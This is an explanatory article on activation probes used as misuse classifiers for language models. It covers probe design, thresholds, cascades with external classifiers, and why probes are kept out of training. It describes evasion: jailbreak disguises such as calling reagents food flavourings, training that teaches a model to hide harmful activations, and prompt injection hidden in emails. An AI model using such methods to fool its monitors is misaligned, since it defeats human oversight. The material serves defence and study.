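# Activation probes as misuse classifiers kept out of the model's training

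## What an activation probe is, and what keeping it out of training means

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text, to estimate whether the text has some property. AI developers use such probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs them on its Gemini models. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind for GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic has run one on live traffic to Claude. The protected model is the model whose activations the probe reads and whose misuse the probe is meant to detect.

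A developer with a working probe could also use its results to train the protected model. Many safety researchers advise against this because they worry that training would lower the probe's score without removing the harmful behaviour, so the probe would no longer detect it. When a probe is kept out of training, its results may stop an answer or alert a reviewer, but they don't affect the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.

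### From text to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer of the model turns that list into a new one. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Each layer also draws on earlier tokens, so the activation at the last word of a question carries information about the whole question.

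The simplest probe is linear. It has a list of weights w, one for each entry of the activation h, and a constant b. The score is w · h + b, where w · h is the sum of each weight times its matching entry. Suppose activations had only two entries, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. A request with activation h = (3, 1) scores 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 8, and a request with h = (1, 0) scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 − 5 = −2.

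On graph paper, the points that score exactly 0 form a straight line, with the harmful side above it and the harmless side below. The point (3, 1) lies 1.6 units from that line (its score of 8 divided by 5, the length of w). Only movement towards or away from the line changes the score. The point (7, −2) is far from (3, 1) but also scores 8, because the step between them is parallel to the line. A linear probe therefore measures activations along only one direction.

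Published formulas usually pass the score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a number between 0 and 1. A score of 8 becomes 0.9997, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The sigmoid keeps the scores in the same order, so an example can use the raw scores instead.

Text has many tokens, so the probe has to combine many activations or scores into one decision. Kramár and colleagues study probes that classify the user's prompt using activations from a layer in the middle of the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compute a score at every token while Claude is writing, so the system can cut off an answer partway through.

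A probe adds very little computation because the protected model has to compute h anyway. This is its main advantage over an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is misuse. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service. Their best probe performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Developers can also combine the two in a cascade, in which the probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the external classifier.

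### The threshold and its two errors

The developer picks a threshold, and the system acts on any request that scores above it. With the threshold at 0, the system acts on the request at (3, 1) and lets the one at (1, 0) through.

Harder cases have closer scores. Suppose a network administrator asks how a known attack works in order to block it, and the activation is (2, 0.5), for a score of 3. Someone else hides a request for malware inside a short story, and the activation is (1, 1), for a score of 2. A threshold of 0 flags both, so the administrator's request is a false positive. A threshold of 4 flags neither, so the malware request is a false negative. No threshold classifies both correctly, because the harmless request has the higher score. Only a probe with a different w and b could separate them.

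The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. As the threshold rises, the false positive rate can only fall or stay the same, and the false negative rate can only rise or stay the same, so the choice of threshold depends on which error does more harm. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives than for earlier models. It set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it considers benign, as a "safety margin" against missing dangerous ones.

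Cybersecurity misuse is hard for any classifier to identify because penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and criminals do much the same thing without it. Anthropic points out that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. If a user mentions neither, or lies about both, a classifier cannot determine from the text or the activations computed from it whether the work is authorised.

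### Why a model that refuses still needs a classifier

Developers already train their models to refuse harmful requests, but some inputs, called jailbreaks, still get a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because anyone attempting a complicated attack would need to ask more than one question.

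A model that refuses most harmful requests can be made to comply with most of them. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when the testers simply asked, and with 84.9% when they also supplied the opening words of the answer for it to continue.

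Newer models do better. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still didn't refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of avoiding refusal at least once in ten tries. This is only a rough estimate, because attempts aren't independent in practice and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless.

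With a misuse classifier in place, an input that gets past the model's refusals must also get past the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first such system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% on a model that already had safety training. Those classifiers classified text rather than activations, so the figure supports having a separate check but doesn't by itself show that a probe would do as well.

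Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give practical reasons for keeping the safety check separate from the model. Training the main model to also do safety classification, or to resist attacks by itself, risks side effects on its other abilities and complicates an already complex training process. It also makes the system harder to patch, whereas a team can replace a separate classifier when a new attack appears without changing the model.

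### From diagnostic tool to monitor

Probes began as a way of studying neural networks. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier at successive layers of image-recognition networks to find out how easily it could read off the correct label at each depth. In one network, ResNet-50, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. They compared the probes to thermometers and blocked any training signal from passing back into the network, so that measuring it could not change the result. Later researchers applied the method to harmful content. Zou and colleagues halted a model's answer as soon as a probe flagged a token, and by 2026 developers were using probes on commercial models. In a misuse monitor, preventing the probe from influencing the network is also supposed to keep the detector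 working.

### Three uses of a probe's output

In the simplest use, the probe only reads the model's activations. The developer uses its output to stop the answer or send it to an external classifier or a human reviewer, and does not change the protected model's weights.

A team can also use probe scores to shape the next model. It might delete every training conversation that scores above 0, sample several answers to each question and train on the one with the lowest score, or train four candidate models and release the one that scores lowest on a set of harmful requests. All of these apply selection pressure, which is the influence a probe has on a model when its output is used to choose data, answers or training runs. This influence exists even when no gradient (the calculation of which way to adjust each weight in training) passes through the probe. Picking one of four finished models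 passes on at most two bits of information from the probe, while filtering millions of conversations can pass on far more.

The remaining use is to include the score in the training objective, either as a penalty in the loss that training reduces or as part of the reward that reinforcement learning increases. This is gradient pressure, meaning change to the model's weights computed from an objective that includes the probe's output. Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, distinguishes the two forms because they give training different amounts of information.

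If the probe's score is used in a loss, training can differentiate through the probe. In the example, the gradient of the score with respect to h is w, or (3, 4), so moving h in the opposite direction to w lowers the score fastest. Subtracting 0.4 × (3, 4) from (3, 1) changes the activation to (1.8, −0.6) and the score to −2. The probe now classifies the request as harmless, whether or not the answer has improved. If the score is used in a reward instead, training receives only the final numbers, such as 8 for one answer and −2 for another, and makes answers like the second more likely. Nanda finds this less concerning, though he accepts that it could still break the probe. A commenter on the essay guessed that it is more concerning, because pressure not tied to one particular w might carry over to other probes.

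The argument for keeping a probe out of training is the same as the argument for keeping a test set, which is data held back from training to check the result. Once a measurement has been used in training, a good reading may mean only that the model has learned to produce good readings. Nanda calls this the strongest concern about using a model's internals in training, but he considers it an open empirical question and wants more research on it.

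Freezing a probe is different from keeping it out of training. A frozen probe is one whose parameters, w and b, stay fixed while it is in use. A team could still train the model against a frozen probe, or could refit a probe every month without ever using its scores to train the model.

Some safety training changes activations on purpose. The circuit breakers of Zou and colleagues use a loss that pushes the activations behind harmful answers to right angles with their original directions, which disrupts those answers. A probe only reads the activations. In the two-entry example, such training might move (3, 1) to (1, −3), which the old probe would score at −14.

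### Who can defeat a probe

Obfuscation is a change in activations or text that lowers the probe's score while the harmful content remains. Either a user or a training process can cause it.

A user can change the input but not the weights of the model or the probe. The user rewords the request until its activation moves from (3, 1) to somewhere like (1, 0). Attackers have already used such disguises against classifiers that read text. In tests by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, attackers got Claude to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, and they scattered the pieces of a harmful question through computer code for the model to reassemble. An adaptive attacker also changes the attack in response to what the defence does.

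Training changes the model's weights. The user sends the same words as before, but the retrained model produces the activations (1, 0) instead of (3, 1). This can happen without anyone intending it if the objective favours low probe scores, because shifting the activations may be easier than removing the harmful behaviour.

Keeping the probe out of training addresses only the risk that training teaches the model to hide what the probe detects. Users can still try to evade the probe by rewording their requests, which requires no access to the weights. Kramár and colleagues state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

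Keeping a probe out of training also doesn't prevent representation drift, in which ordinary training changes the model's activations without any pressure to hide anything. Drift alone can cause a frozen probe to start missing harmful requests, even if its scores have never influenced the training data.

Three questions remain. Does keeping the probe out of training prevent training from producing obfuscation, given the many ways its scores can indirectly influence the next model? How well does a fixed probe work against attackers who can keep testing it and changing their wording? If a developer later decides to use the probe's results in retraining, what happens to the model and the probe?

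## Training a probe on a frozen model

To train a probe, a safety team starts with a finished language model and keeps its weights fixed, or "frozen". The team runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations, trains the probe to predict the labels from them, and tests it on other kinds of examples. Because this process doesn't change the model, it can't teach the model to hide anything from the probe. The harder problem at this stage is getting the probe to detect misuse rather than something that merely accompanied misuse in the training examples.

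### Collecting the examples

The team needs harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that look harmful (hard negatives). Without hard negatives, a probe for cyberattacks could separate the training examples by detecting the topic of computer security, and it would then flag harmless requests from network administrators.

For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts select and label both the attacks and the hard negatives. The hard negatives include questions about how the 2017 Equifax data breach worked, requests to review code for vulnerabilities, and questions from people learning about security. Some are synthetic conversations that resemble a gradual attack but never become malicious. The training set had only 3,175 examples.

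Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic trained their probe on synthetic text. Claude models wrote about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, following a written "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted content. Many of the prompts were disguised with jailbreak templates, ciphers or other languages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their later probe on about a quarter of the exchanges they had, and found that adding more didn't improve it.

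Synthetic examples can contain words that reveal their labels. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. When they asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied on a few words to signal high or low stakes. They then had GPT-4o first invent a situation and then write requests based on it in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also fitted a simple classifier to word counts and removed the examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" determined its prediction.

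### Recording the activations

Next the team runs each example through the model and records the activations at one or more layers. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer halfway through Gemini. McKenzie and colleagues tried several layers on held-out training data and chose layer 31 of 80.

Kramár and colleagues recommend storing the activations on disk, so that a team can try many probe designs without running the protected model again. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues recommend computing them during probe training instead, because their Anthropic probe reads every layer. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, at two bytes per number, one token takes about 8 kilobytes at one layer and 377 kilobytes across all of them. Moving that much data can take longer than recomputing the activations.

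A team can also add text to the input before recording activations, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues appended a question asking whether the input contained harmful biological information, and trained a "suffix probe" on the activation at the final token. The question prompts the model to gather the relevant information at that position. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a version that uses less compute, in which a 29-token suffix branches off after the user's prompt and reuses the computation already done for it. The suffix improved detection on benchmarks absent from the probe's training data. Even a suffix with a meaningless criterion helped the probe rank malicious inputs above benign ones, while naming the real classes improved detection at low false positive rates.

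### Where the gradient stops

Fitting the probe means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, usually binary cross-entropy. If the sigmoid gives a probability p of harm, the loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. With a label of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the gradient is (p − label) × h for the weights w and p − label for the constant b.

The earlier probe, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, incorrectly scored the administrator's harmless request (2, 0.5) higher than the malware request (1, 1), at 3 versus 2. These scores correspond to misuse probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88. The administrator's request contributes 0.95 × (2, 0.5) to the gradient for w, and the malware request contributes −0.12 × (1, 1), for a total of about (1.79, 0.36). The gradient for b is 0.83.

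Subtracting these gradients once, with a step size of 1, gives w = (1.21, 3.64) and b = −5.83. The administrator's request now scores −1.58 and the malware request −0.98. A threshold of −1.3 separates them, and it still flags the harmful request at (3, 1) and passes the harmless one at (1, 0).

Training the probe leaves all four activations unchanged. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the activation, (p − label) × w, which for the administrator's request was 0.95 × (3, 4), or (2.86, 3.81). Backpropagating that gradient into the model's weights would be gradient pressure, but probe training omits this step.

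When the probe trains on activations saved to disk, the model isn't running, so gradients can't reach its weights. If the model runs inside the training loop instead, the team has to set the software to treat activations as constants and update only the probe's parameters. A programming error here could let training change the model's weights, but the team can check for this by comparing the weights before and after.

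Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested a larger classifier that leaves the protected model unchanged. They retrained a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier and kept the original final layer for producing answers. Both use the same earlier layers, which stay fixed. This classifier performed about as well as a separate one that took a quarter as much compute to run as the protected model, while using roughly the compute of a single layer.

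### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues has to give a usable score before the answer is complete. At token t, it joins the activations from all layers into one long list ψₜ and computes a raw score, or logit:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

A single token can get a high score by accident. During training, the researchers therefore average the logits of the last 16 tokens:

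sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose the window is 4 tokens long and five tokens have logits −4, −4, 5, −4 and −4. The first four average −1.75, and so do the last four, so the isolated 5 never takes the average above 0. If the logits are −4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the averages are 1.25 and then 3. The average rises because the high logits continue, even though none reaches 5. When the probe is in use, the researchers replace the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running value. The system then stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16 logits.

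Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, meaning a request and its answer. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to harmful instructions. An ordinary loss applies the exchange's label to every token, so the opening is labeled harmful in one case and harmless in the other. The probe minimizes this loss by giving the opening a 0.5 probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is harmful.

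The solution is to give more weight to the positions with the highest scores:

L = Σₜ aₜ × BCE(label, σ(sₜ)), where aₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, σ is the sigmoid, and the weights aₜ add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

An exchange might have just two positions, an opening with a smoothed score of −3 and a continuation with a score of 3. The weights are then 0.0025 and 0.9975. If the exchange is harmful, the opening has a loss of 3.05 but adds less than 0.01 to the total weighted loss of 0.06. A plain average of the two losses would be 1.55, and training on it would push the opening's score up. With the weighted loss, the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty.

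If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the same weights make the total loss 3.04. Training therefore strongly corrects confident false alarms. This suits a system that scores answers as they appear, because a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

The researchers compared versions of the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system to test it. They used only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been in the training data, and set each version's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The probe that read every layer let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. The version without smoothing or weighting did worst. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best.

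Performance peaked at a window of about 16 tokens and got worse with much longer ones. Two other losses, based on the highest score so far, also did worse. Using the maximum can make training difficult because only the highest-scoring token passes a gradient to the probe. All these comparisons replay recorded attacks, so they rank the designs but don't measure how well any of them resists someone attacking it directly.

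### Why averaging fails on long inputs

A prompt to Gemini can run to about a million tokens. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested scores every token and takes the mean:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · hⱼ

Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that score 8 each, and every other token scores −2. In a 40-token prompt, the mean score is 3. If an attacker pastes the same request into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the mean falls to −1.9998, so a probe that averages token scores can miss the request. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues described this problem in 2025. They kept the probe they had trained on mean scores, but at inference they used the maximum of an exponential moving average of the token scores.

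An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns hⱼ into a shorter list uⱼ. The probe then learns a list q, which determines how much each token counts, and a list v, which determines its score:

f = Σⱼ exp(q · uⱼ) (v · uⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · uⱼ)

Each pair of q and v is called a head, and the probe adds up the results of several heads. Suppose q · u is 5 higher for the harmful tokens, so each one has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a harmless token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the 20 harmful ones have 75% of the total weight and the weighted average is 5.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they have 0.3% of the weight and the average is −1.97. The attention probe works on longer prompts than the mean does, but with enough harmless text it fails in the same way.

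The MultiMax probe takes the highest score for each head and adds these up:

f = Σ over heads of maxⱼ (v · uⱼ)

Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, so the harmful request in the example scores 8 however long the prompt is. But a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score high by accident. As a compromise, the rolling-means probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest of those averages. A short harmful passage can still raise the score, but a single odd token usually has less influence than it would on a plain maximum.

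Kramár and colleagues tested the designs by placing cyberattack requests at the start or end of a large body of code, or just before its last part. They made harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives their results.

| Probe | Long-context attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
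| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The researchers trained the first five probes only on short prompts. On long prompts, the mean and attention probes raised few false alarms because they flagged almost nothing, including attacks. One MultiMax variant with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers selected the rolling-means probe for further experiments. It solved the problem with long prompts but still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

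The last row shows that an attention probe can handle long prompts if it trains on them. The activations for these prompts don't all fit in the training hardware's memory, so the team had to move them in and out continually, and training cost 22 times as much. The probe's overall error on the test data was 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. This is a weighted average over nine test sets, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary requests.

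Averaging works well for some inputs. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, the mean, attention and softmax probes (the last weights each token by its own score) did better than probes that took a maximum. These three designs use every token, and the whole conversation often determined whether it was high-stakes. A team therefore has to choose a design for the inputs it expects, but an attacker who can paste in a code repository controls how long those inputs are.

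### What a probe costs to run

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377 thousand arithmetic operations per token. Running one token through Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as an external classifier, takes about 8 billion operations.

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per weight. Assuming 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, the total is 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion parameters for the 4B model without its image component, which gives about 7.8 billion operations.

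The dimensions in the probe calculation are wrong for Gemma 3 27B. Its configuration file, as quoted on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, gives 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The older Gemma 2 27B is the one with 46 layers, according to the model list in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). With the correct dimensions, the probe needs about 667 thousand operations per token. The small classifier then needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe, instead of 21,000 times, so the conclusion still holds.

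Attention probes are also cheap, although their formula seems to require going back over the whole text at every new token. Kramár and colleagues show that each head can keep a running average and update it:

new average = old average + β × (new token's score − old average)

Here β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. Each head stores two numbers, the average and the total weight (as a logarithm), so the system can discard the activation. A suffix probe takes more compute because the protected model has to process the extra text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put this compute at about 3% of the model's, against 0.1% for a mean probe, though they give the 0.1% figure only as an illustration.

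### Choosing a probe and testing it on different data

A probe that does well on held-out examples from its own training set may still fail on real traffic. Kramár and colleagues used separate prompts, of different kinds, for training, validation (choosing among probes) and testing. The ordinary training requests included traffic from one Google product, while validation and testing used traffic from another. Validation used requests unrelated to coding, and testing used only coding requests. Jailbreaks appeared only in the test set. They also removed 1,711 of 2,147 long-context attacks from the final evaluation because the short requests inside them matched training examples.

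Different random starting parameters lead to different trained probes. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starts, or seeds, and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by an average of 0.008 compared with taking the median probe. Design mattered more, with a median test loss of 0.064 for the mean linear probe and 0.025 for the best design. The seed with the best test result was often much better than the one chosen by validation loss, so the validation set was only a rough guide to performance on other data.

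They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best, to search for designs automatically. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible performance. Two of the designs it found took maxima over tokens, much as MultiMax does. The final design had a test error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected rolling-means probe.

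Some of the early progress in this search was luck, because AlphaEvolve favoured designs that got a good random seed. Its feedback also included some long-context data, which was used only to test the other probes. The researchers doubt that this distorted the comparison much, because they retrained the designs on their final training data, and the designs also performed well on a different model with twelve other datasets.

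Picking the best of 100 seeds or 2,500 designs changes only the probe, so it puts no selection pressure on Gemini.

McKenzie and colleagues measured how much performance a probe can lose when it moves from synthetic training data to realistic conversations. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted for the same task.

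### Shortcuts that pass the test

Testing a probe on new data doesn't expose a misleading pattern that the new data share with the training set. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such a pattern in probes that detect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page so that an AI agent will follow them when it reads the text for its user. The attacker is a third party, not the user, but the probes work the same way as misuse probes.

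Kale and Vishwanath ran six open models as agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. They trained probes using the method from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The positive examples were moments when the agent had just read an injected instruction, and the negative examples were other moments in the same attacked conversations. The injections tended to arrive at predictable steps and lengthened the text the agent had just read, so a probe could get most labels right from position and length.

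The researchers tested this by fitting a classifier to seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest text, with no access to the words or the activations. They compared classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In applications that also appeared in the training data, this classifier scored 0.96 to 0.98 and the activation probes scored nearly 1.00. Because the classifier did almost as well without the words or activations, the probes' high score was little evidence that they had detected the injections.

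Kale and Vishwanath tested what the probes had learned by building matched negatives, harmless examples that share everything with an attack except the injected request. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting, a block of text addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name, but contains a harmless notice, such as a meeting moving to Friday. The standard probes flagged most examples of both kinds. They still ranked attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87, so they had learned something about injections, but they also responded to the stage of the conversation and to the formatting.

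The researchers then added clean conversations and look-alikes to the training data as negatives, and plain-text attacks without the special formatting as positives. The table compares the probes at the default probability threshold of 0.5, using the median result across the six models.

| Share flagged | Standard probe | Probe with matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins, familiar applications | 80% | 17% |
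| Look-alikes, familiar applications | 98% | 11% |
| Plain-text attacks, familiar applications | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twins, new applications | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alikes, new applications | 94% | 10% |
| Plain-text attacks, new applications | 95% | 58% |

The new probe's slightly different fitting method wasn't the main reason for the improvement. A probe fitted with the new method on the old data still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in familiar applications. Using matched clean examples also mattered. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%.

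A classifier that used only word counts from the latest text flagged 81% of look-alikes after training on the old data and 4% after training on the new data, so activations weren't the cause of the problem. A team building a misuse probe could apply the same remedy by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length, format and vocabulary.

Removing the shortcuts made the probe worse at catching plain-text attacks in new applications (last row of the table). The probe with matched negatives caught 58% of them, while the standard probe caught 95%. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, because the matched-negatives probe gave lower scores overall in new applications. It still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78.

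Kale and Vishwanath also measured how many of the attacks that had fooled the agent each probe would catch in new applications. Which probe caught more depended on how they set the threshold. When they set it to flag 1% of normal text in the applications used for training, the new probe caught 82% of these attacks and the standard probe caught 80%. When they set it to flag 1% of normal text in the new application itself, the new probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%.

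## Setting thresholds and sending suspicious traffic to a second classifier

The threshold affected which of Kale and Vishwanath's probes caught more attacks, so a team can't judge a probe without considering how it will use the scores. The right threshold depends on what the system does when a score crosses it and how much damage that action does when the probe is wrong.

### From a score to an action

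A system can let an exchange through, escalate it to a classifier that uses more compute, or stop the answer. It can also log the flag so investigators can review the account later and decide whether to ban it. On some models, Anthropic uses a milder form of refusal, in which an older, less capable model answers the flagged request.

Escalating a harmless request to the second classifier wastes some computation. Refusing it deprives someone of an answer, and a mistaken ban can cut a customer off from the whole service.

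In the earlier example, a threshold of 0 flagged both the disguised malware request and the network administrator's harmless one. If the system sends flagged requests to a second classifier instead of blocking them, that classifier can still let the administrator's request through.

Suppose a probe flags 5.5% of a million exchanges. If the system refuses every flagged exchange, it refuses 55,000 requests, nearly all of them likely to be harmless. It could instead send all 55,000 to a second classifier. If that classifier clears 99% of them, the system refuses 550.

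A probe that only escalates can therefore have a much lower threshold and miss fewer attacks. The attacks it still misses get through, because the second classifier never receives them. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first-stage threshold in their first cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data.

### Anthropic's cascade

That first cascade used two external classifiers. The final design puts a probe in front, and the researchers tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works as follows:

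1. A linear probe scores the exchange continuously while Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer.
2. If the score stays below the escalation threshold, the answer continues and no other classifier runs.
3. If the score crosses that threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the logits of the probe and the external classifier, and refuses if the result is above a final threshold.

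The formula for the combined score is:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose both thresholds are 0. A student's chemistry question scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the answer continues. A disguised request for weapons information scores 6 on the probe but only −2 on the classifier because of the disguise. The combined score is 3.3 − 0.9 = 2.4, so the system refuses. If the classifier alone decided escalated cases, the system would have answered that request.

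If another disguised request scores −1 on the probe, the classifier never runs, though it might have given the request 8, for a combined score of 3.05 and a refusal. A cascade like this depends on the probe remaining sensitive, because the external classifier can't compensate if the probe's scores for harmful requests fall.

The researchers ran this system in shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, so its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The table compares this system with the others they built. An exchange classifier reads the request and answer together, whereas the previous generation used a separate classifier for each.

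| System | Compute, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that running it on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would add roughly 1% to compute. The 5.4-fold compute saving and 0.036% refusal rate in the abstract of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' conference version are for the cascade without a probe.

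Simple arithmetic explains most of the compute saved by adding the probe. In the cascade of two external classifiers, the first reads all traffic and uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which reads about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit for each exchange it reads, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. A probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. The researchers report the same eightfold reduction.

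The fortyfold figure also includes a threefold saving from a newer external classifier and better engineering, which a developer could get without a probe or a cascade.

The probe did not reduce refusals, since the cascade refused less without it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which refused 0.38% in an earlier study, but the researchers' own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%. In these comparisons, the probe's clear benefit is that it uses less compute.

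### Whether the probe and the classifier make different mistakes

Averaging two classifiers' scores helps most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested this on the recorded attacks they used to compare probe designs. They set every classifier and combination to the same 0.1% refusal rate. The probe combined with the small external classifier missed far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining two external classifiers helped only modestly, although it used more compute.

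They also compared how the classifiers ranked the attacks, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The probe's ranking correlated less with the small external classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings did with each other. This suggests that the activations contain information that the external classifiers don't use, or use differently.

The independence is only partial, because the probe in this experiment learned from another text classifier's scores for the training exchanges and could inherit that classifier's mistakes. Labels from the synthetic data worked about as well. The researchers also chose the weights for each pair using the same attacks they reported results on, which tends to overstate how well the combinations perform. This probably matters little for the probe and small classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well as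 the best ones.

At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A biology student would notice this difference even if the average user didn't. This is another reason to let the external classifier contribute to the decision before the system refuses.

### Why most refusals can be mistaken

We can't tell from a refusal rate how many refusals were correct. Anthropic's announcement gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines the figure as the share of all queries that the system refused. The two definitions differ because the second includes correctly refused queries, which are a small share of traffic but a large share of refusals.

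At the measured rates, the probe escalates 55,000 of every million exchanges and the system refuses 500. The number of truly harmful exchanges and the number of those the system refuses are unknown, so this example uses invented figures of 100 and 95 per million.

Under these assumptions, 405 of the 500 refusals are mistaken, or 81%. The classifier is still accurate by the usual measures, with a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive rate of about 0.04% (405 out of 999,900). Most refusals are wrong because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a small false positive rate produces more mistaken refusals than there are harmful exchanges.

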